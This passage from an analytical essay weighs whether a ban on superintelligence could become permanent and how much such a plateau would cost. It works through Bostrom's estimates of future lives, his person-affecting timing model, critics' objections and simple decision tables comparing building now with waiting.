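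The arithmetic counts only the years lost, but waiting can also be dangerous. If civilisation has a 0.01 per cent chance of destroying itself each year until it has a superintelligence to protect it, waiting a century adds about one percentage point of risk. At that rate, a ban that made superintelligence one percentage point safer would justify a delay of about a hundred years, rather than ten million.

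Bostrom described a danger like this to Read. If people develop advanced synthetic biology, then molecular nanotechnology and then superintelligence, they face three separate risks. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, he thinks it could handle the other two. With a 10 per cent risk at each step, people would have about a 73 per cent chance of surviving all three, compared with 90 per cent if they faced only the risk from superintelligence. He added that the real choice is more complicated, because people also need time to prepare for AI.

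There is another objection to assuming that the future will be so long. *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a digest of a paper on existential risk, describes a model in which humanity faces some risk of extinction every century. Removing all of this century's risk is then worth no more than one century of civilisation. For example, if the risk were 10 per cent in every century, people could expect nine more centuries on average. Removing the risk from the first century only would raise that to ten.

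In the same example, cutting the first century's risk from 10 to 9 per cent would gain about ten years. The enormous gains in *Astronomical Waste* require people to survive the present danger and then become much safer. A superintelligence might make them safer, but so might better institutions, or settlements far enough apart that no single disaster could reach them all.

People who care only about those alive today should also reject the ten-million-year figure, since none of them would survive the delay. Bostrom made this exception himself in 2003, arguing that such people have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the benefits arrive.

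### "Now or never"

People often cite premise 5 as a reason not to wait, arguing that if superintelligence isn't built now, humanity may never have its benefits. Yudkowsky and Soares call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They think the real choice is between rushing ahead, which they expect would kill everyone, and taking the time to do the job properly.

They are right that the stunting argument gives no reason to hurry. But even under their plan, somebody would have to lift the ban once the enhanced researchers had finished their work, and the people who had kept it in place for so long might not agree that it was time.

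Bostrom told Read he worried that the growing attention to AI's dangers might go too far and lead to "a permafrost, some situation where it is never developed". AI could become so stigmatised that nobody could say anything good about it. In 2023 he still considered this unlikely, though more likely than a year earlier, and he thought people should be slightly *more* concerned about AI than they were. In his 2026 paper, he warns that a brief moratorium could become "a de facto permaban", or that governments could keep extending it without formally making it permanent.

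Bostrom thinks the risk of a pause becoming permanent depends on who pauses. If the leading company slows down on its own to take more precautions, the pause ends when a competitor catches up. In early 2026 he estimated that the leader was a few months ahead. A government moratorium could last much longer. He thinks it would be more likely to become permanent if it came from a mass political movement against AI than if officials introduced it for practical reasons.

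An international ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because if every country enforced it tightly, development could not continue anywhere. If some countries didn't enforce it, work could carry on in secret or in the least cooperative states. This is a problem for supporters of a temporary ban, since the measures that would make it effective would also make it harder to end.

Even so, the worry falls well short of showing that a ban would be permanent. A ban could last too long for the reasons given, but it is less likely to last a million years. Premise 5 is therefore weak as a general claim about failing to build superintelligence. Anyone who uses it against a particular ban needs to explain why nobody would repeal or break that ban.

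### What people have proposed

None of the main proposals calls for a permanent ban. A 2025 public statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its supporters would presumably allow development once both conditions were met, but the statement doesn't specify how much scientific agreement or public support would be enough.

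The safety condition might also be hard to meet during a prohibition. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom assumes that safety research would progress fastest once developers had a system ready to launch, because researchers could then study the system itself and perhaps get its help. Before that, they have to work with theories and weaker systems. A prohibition strict enough to keep anyone from reaching that stage could slow the research needed to lift the prohibition. Partly for this reason, Bostrom favours moving quickly until such a system exists and then being ready to pause briefly before using it widely.

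Ord's moratorium would also depend on public support. He thinks building superintelligence would be extraordinarily hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it. He hasn't decided exactly what the moratorium should prohibit, but his options include a ceiling on what AI systems can do, a limit on how much they improve each year, and restrictions on the computing power companies may use to automate AI research.

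Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, although an early deal on AI systems that help to improve AI might be harder. People now have to extrapolate to see the danger, but if progress is gradual, they will later see it in the systems around them. Leaders who fear for their own families and countries won't need a subtle argument to persuade them. He also doubts that either country could safely win a race. If the United States were about to gain the power to disable China's nuclear weapons, for instance, China would have a strong reason to attack first.

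Each side would need to check that the other was keeping its word. Ord mentions inspections and chips that report their location. He also takes encouragement from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their nuclear bomber fleets by sawing aircraft in half on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see the pieces. He suggests that the two sides of an AI agreement could destroy matching numbers of AI chips in a similar way. If stockpiles of chips still threatened the agreement, governments could also restrict the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment.

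Measures like these would lower the yearly chance of breakdown. That would raise the risk of permanence, but a renewal date could offset some of the increase. Suppose a treaty expired every twenty years unless its members renewed it, and they had a 90 per cent chance of doing so each time. It would have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of lasting through fifty renewals. But it would have a 10 per cent chance of lapsing at the first one, possibly before anyone knew how to build a superintelligence safely.

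## How much would be lost, and what risk it would justify

According to premise 6, it would be a grave loss if governments did keep renewing a ban forever and people never found another way to develop the technologies they were missing. The size of the loss matters because building a superintelligence might kill everyone, and people can't decide how much of that risk to accept without some idea of what they would lose by never building one.

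### How large the future could be

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom gave three estimates of how much human life the future could hold, and he meant all of them as lower limits.

| Where people live | Main assumptions | Amount of life |
|---|---|---|
| Only on Earth | A billion people at a time, for a billion years | 10¹⁶ lives of about 100 years, or 10¹⁸ life-years |
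| On planets around other stars | About 10¹⁹ Sun-like stars within reach, one in a thousand with a planet that can support a billion people for a billion years | 10³⁴ life-years |
| In computers, as simulated minds | The same stars, each powering about 10²⁵ minds for five billion years | 10⁵⁴ life-years |

The last two figures have since grown. Newberry reports in *How many lives does the future hold* that Bostrom's 2014 book gives at least 10³⁵ human lives, or 10⁵⁸ if digital people count. At 100 years per life, these are about a thousand and a million times the 2013 figures, respectively.

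The Earth-only estimate doesn't require superintelligence, only that a population of a billion, about an eighth of the present one, survives on Earth for a billion years. Bostrom's most startling claim relies only on this estimate. He calculated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematical statistician Olle Häggström recalls feeling extremely uneasy that politicians might take this claim literally. The calculation applies to extinction but not to a plateau, because a civilisation that stayed on Earth for a billion years without superintelligence would still have all 10¹⁶ lives.

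A plateau could also prevent the much larger amounts of life in the other two estimates, but those depend on space settlement and simulated minds. Superintelligence is relevant to them only if people can't develop those technologies without it. Self-replicating probes were the test case for which premise 4 looked weakest, and whole brain emulation was one of the possible substitutes for superintelligence. So even someone who accepts Bostrom's arithmetic can't count all 10³⁴ or 10⁵⁴ life-years as losses from a ban.

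The loss also depends on how much the number of people matters. If value adds up across people, settling other stars makes the future 10¹⁶ times better than staying on Earth, so the plateau would lose almost all of the value. The loss is much smaller for someone who cares about how well people live but not how many there are. If an average life scored 8 on the plateau and 10 in a mature civilisation, the plateau would lose a fifth of the value.

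Counting life-years can even hide the benefit of reversing ageing. If Earth can support only a billion people at a time, longer lives leave room for fewer births, and the total stays at 10¹⁸ life-years. Those years would be divided among about 7 × 10¹⁴ people living 1,400 years each, instead of 10¹⁶ people living a century each. That is an improvement only if one life of 1,400 years is better than fourteen lives of a century.

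### "Potential" for what?

Whether a loss of potential is bad depends on what the potential is for. A teenager may have the potential to become a surgeon and also the potential to become a burglar, and few parents would mourn the loss of the second. A mature civilisation could likewise fill the galaxy with happy people or with prisons. Writers often describe the loss as a loss of humanity's potential, which makes a value judgement sound like a fact about humanity. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe does specify *desirable* development, but people can easily leave out that word and still treat the loss as a catastrophe.

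Supporters of premise 6 can avoid the problem by naming specific goods. Bostrom writes that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. At that rate, 62 billion people would die over a thousand years. If a superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths and nothing else could, the loss would be enormous even to someone who doesn't care about filling the galaxy.

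How much would be lost also depends on whose benefit counts. On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist now count, so the absence of 10³⁴ life-years around distant stars harms nobody. An impersonal view also counts people who may or may not come to exist, so their absence can be a loss.

### Would life on a plateau be good enough?

Many people would prefer a comfortable plateau to a world that machines had transformed beyond recognition. When Bostrom posted his 2026 paper on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one commenter pointed out that much of humanity distrusts the pursuit of immortality and has told stories about it since Gilgamesh. Another commenter, Jan Kulveit, said that people may want to live in a world they understand.

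Bostrom replied that a superintelligence could help with that by explaining things better and perhaps by improving people's minds. He also thinks most people already live among devices they don't understand. This seems right, since few people could explain how their phone works, and it rarely bothers them.

It is harder to tell whether contentment shows that people are missing nothing. Some people hold that a life of about seventy years is complete and that further years add little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and suspects that it comes from seeing old age combined with illness, loneliness and pain. In a study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Relatives and other representatives underestimated how much the patients wanted to keep their time.

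Those patients were judging a year of life, not a thousand years or a different kind of civilisation. Still, their answers are a reason not to assume that people on a plateau would be content to die at 90 just because everyone before them did.

### If suffering matters most

Some people would prefer a smaller future because it would contain less suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Minimalist Axiologies* (2024) gives reasons to doubt the "offsetting premise", the assumption that enough happiness can make up for suffering. It covers Buddhist, Epicurean and more recent versions of this doubt.

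If no amount of happiness can offset an unbearable year of life, Bostrom's numbers become a reason against settling other stars. Suppose that one life-year in a million is unbearable. A civilisation that stayed on Earth would have 10¹² unbearable years, and one that settled other stars would have 10²⁸. The second future would be far worse, however wonderful its remaining years were.

A mature civilisation might make such years much rarer, for instance through better medicine. But it would have to make them more than 10¹⁶ times rarer to end up with less total suffering than the civilisation on Earth. It could also stay small. On a suffering-focused view, a few billion people who had excellent pain relief and never settled other stars might be better than either a plateau or a settled galaxy, and they might still need a superintelligence to develop that pain relief. These views are therefore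 reasons mainly against the size of the mature future, and much less against its technology.

### A plateau would still be dangerous

Something might also destroy the comfortable plateau. If the risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year, a civilisation lasts 1,000 years on average. With a billion people, that comes to 10¹⁰ lives, a millionth of the number in Bostrom's Earth-only estimate. To last a billion years on average, a civilisation would have to cut the yearly risk to about one in a billion.

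Most of a 0.1 per cent yearly risk would have to come from dangers that people have created, such as engineered diseases, because *Homo sapiens* would almost certainly not have lasted about 300,000 years if nature alone had posed a risk that high. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that shared human goals could help with these human-made dangers. If it lowered the yearly risk to one in a million, civilisation would last a million years on average instead of a thousand.

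This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the plateau is safe, but it changes the loss from living on without some wonderful invention to going extinct for lack of protection. It also relies on premise 4 again, because better institutions might provide much of the same protection.

### When only people alive today count

In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom set aside future generations and asked what would be best for people who already exist. He first compared launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one.

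Without it, he gives the average person 40 more years, because global life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and half the world's people are younger than a little over 30. With it, he assumes that everyone could keep the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, as in his older estimate of a thousand-year life. He now puts that rate at about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

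(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

So *x* can be as high as 97 per cent. At that level, a person has a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years, and 3 per cent of 1,400 is 42.

The result depends heavily on what people would get in each case:

| Years left without superintelligence | Years left with it | Highest risk that still raises life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,400 | 97 per cent |
| 100 | 1,400 | 93 per cent |
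| 700 | 1,400 | 50 per cent |
| 40 | 60 | 33 per cent |

The last row is also Bostrom's and assumes that ageing remains unsolved and superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives. The 97 per cent figure depends on superintelligence solving ageing and on people not doing so soon without it. It doesn't depend on premise 2, though, because a long delay is as bad as a permanent limit for people alive now.

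Bostrom then allowed for waiting while researchers made the technology safer. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth of its remaining value each year. The first year of waiting removes two percentage points of risk, but it also gives the average person about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying before the launch. These effects nearly cancel out, and later years of research remove less risk. The best wait is about eight months. When he also discounted distant years, assumed that life after the launch would be twice as good and made people moderately averse to risk, the best wait rose only to 1.1 years.

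The same equation gives different answers for people of different ages. If each person's yearly risk of death is constant, someone with 60 years left would want to wait about four years, while someone with eight years left would want to launch at once. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore usually favour moving faster.

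### What the critics said

Bostrom warns that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Because readers may take this analysis as encouragement to rush, he holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish it now and leave the impersonal one for later.

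Häggström also objects that Bostrom's model measures how long and how well people live, but people also care about things besides their own welfare, including generations not yet born. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He also thinks that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch a superintelligence, and he finds nothing about consent in the paper.

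On LessWrong, Bostrom answered a similar complaint by returning to his comparison with a patient considering risky surgery. The patient makes the final decision, but someone else can still work out the trade-offs beforehand. This is a fair defence of calculating the trade-offs, but it doesn't answer Häggström's point about consent, because a patient who agrees to surgery doesn't put everyone else's life at risk.

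Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, called the person-affecting view itself "deeply sociopathic". He said that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and that humanity would probably be extinct. The arithmetic supports his claim about gambling, since people with 30 years left would gain on average from a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years and a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. Habryka also imagined that everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. A strict count of living people's years would show no loss, but he thinks practically any politician would call it a catastrophe.

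Bostrom replied that he regards the person-affecting view as only one element of a more plausible position. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people didn't find extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the simplest way. Both sides may be right about ordinary opinion, since people can care about the future of humanity without caring enough to give up much for it.

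Even a little concern for the future changes the result. One commenter reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy to protect future generations. With a 20 per cent starting risk, the best wait before launch rose from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, still far longer than people live now, and the risk at launch fell from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent.

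The model also leaves out fates worse than death. A commenter called cousin_it worried that whoever controls a superintelligence might keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. If there is a 5 per cent chance of 1,400 years of misery as bad as the good years are good, the highest acceptable risk of extinction falls from 97 to 87 per cent. If the chance of misery is 49 per cent, the launch isn't worthwhile even with no risk of extinction.

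Several commenters thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to other ways of extending life, and he agreed that progress on longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. In his paper's example, if the rate of age-related decline were certain to fall by 90 per cent within five years, people could wait 50 years for a safer launch and face less risk of death than they now face in ten years.

In a footnote, Bostrom says that *x* can also stand for the expected share of people who die. The model then treats a 97 per cent chance that everybody dies the same as a certainty that 97 per cent of people die. This looks especially odd from an impersonal point of view, because the first would probably end human history, while the second would leave about 240 million survivors who could rebuild.

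### Build now or wait?

This example uses invented numbers and counts future generations. Suppose that building a superintelligence now has a 20 per cent chance of causing extinction, and that waiting for better safety research would cut this to 5 per cent, but with a chance *q* that the wait becomes permanent.

Let a mature civilisation be worth 1, extinction 0 and a permanently limited civilisation *v*. Ignore for now the time that a temporary wait uses up, which is tiny compared with a billion-year future. Then:

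- building now is worth 0.80
- waiting is worth (1 − q) × 0.95 + q × v

So waiting is better, as long as *v* is below 0.95, when:

q < 0.15 ÷ (0.95 − v)

| Value of a limited civilisation | Waiting is better if the chance of permanence is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16 per cent |
| 0.25 | 21 per cent |
| 0.5 | 33 per cent |
| 0.7 | 60 per cent |
| 0.8 | 100 per cent |

If the limited civilisation is worth more than 0.8, waiting is better even if the limits are certain to be permanent, because a sure 0.8 is worth the same as an 80 per cent chance of 1.

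People disagree about premise 6 largely because they disagree about *v*. Someone who adds up life-years and thinks a plateau rules out space settlement will put *v* at practically zero. The person who scored average lives at 8 and 10 will put it at 0.8. Someone in between might think that each tenfold increase in the number of lives adds the same amount of value. They would put *v* at about a half, because 10¹⁶ has half as many zeros as 10³², the number of 100-year lives in Bostrom's estimate for people settled around other stars. On a suffering-focused view, a plateau might be better than a mature civilisation, in which case *v* is above 1 and permanence is an advantage.

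The amount of safety that waiting buys matters just as much:

| Risk now | Risk after waiting | Limit on *q* if *v* is 0 | Limit on *q* if *v* is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 1 per cent | 4 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 15 per cent | 6 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 5 per cent | 16 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 5 per cent | 47 per cent | 100 per cent |

People who expect superintelligence to be fairly safe already, or who doubt that waiting would let researchers make it much safer, should worry about a delay becoming permanent even if that is unlikely. People who think the present risk is 50 per cent can accept a nearly 50 per cent chance that a delay becomes permanent. Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk is much higher, so they could accept an even higher chance.

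As for *q*, few bans seem likely to last forever. In an earlier example, a ban had a 5 per cent chance of leading to a regime that practically never fails. If *q* is 5 per cent and a limited civilisation is worth nothing, waiting scores about 0.90, compared with 0.80 for building now.

The case for waiting is weaker if civilisation might destroy itself in the meantime. If the chance of that is 0.1 per cent each year until it has a superintelligence, civilisation has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century. In the original example, with *v* at zero, this risk lowers the limit on *q* from 16 to 7 per cent for a century-long wait. If the wait lasts longer than about 172 years, building now is better even if the wait is certain to end.

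Bostrom summarises a 2021 model by Binder in which people should delay superintelligence until the proportional yearly improvement in safety falls to the background risk. Suppose again that the danger from superintelligence starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the rule gives a wait of about 29 years. Bostrom's calculation for people alive today gives eight months at the same rate of safety progress, mostly because the average person's yearly chance of dying is 25 times higher than the background risk to humanity.

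The two views also disagree about the choice between a 20 per cent risk now and a 5 per cent risk later. If only people alive today count, waiting is better than building now only if the wait is shorter than about seven years, even with no chance that it becomes permanent. An impersonal view can favour waiting more than a century. *Astronomical Waste* is the usual source for giving extinction so much weight. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an EA Forum essay, argues against giving risks to human existence an extraordinary moral weight that ordinary risks don't have.

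The calculation should also include doubts about the earlier premises, because a civilisation that never built superintelligence might not be limited at all. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true, as assumed earlier, the first four have a 41 per cent chance of all being true. If a limited civilisation is worth 0, and one that found other routes to the missing technologies is worth 1, never building superintelligence has an expected value of 0.59. If building it carries a 20 per cent risk now and a 5 per cent risk later, waiting is better unless the chance that the delay becomes permanent is above about 42 per cent.
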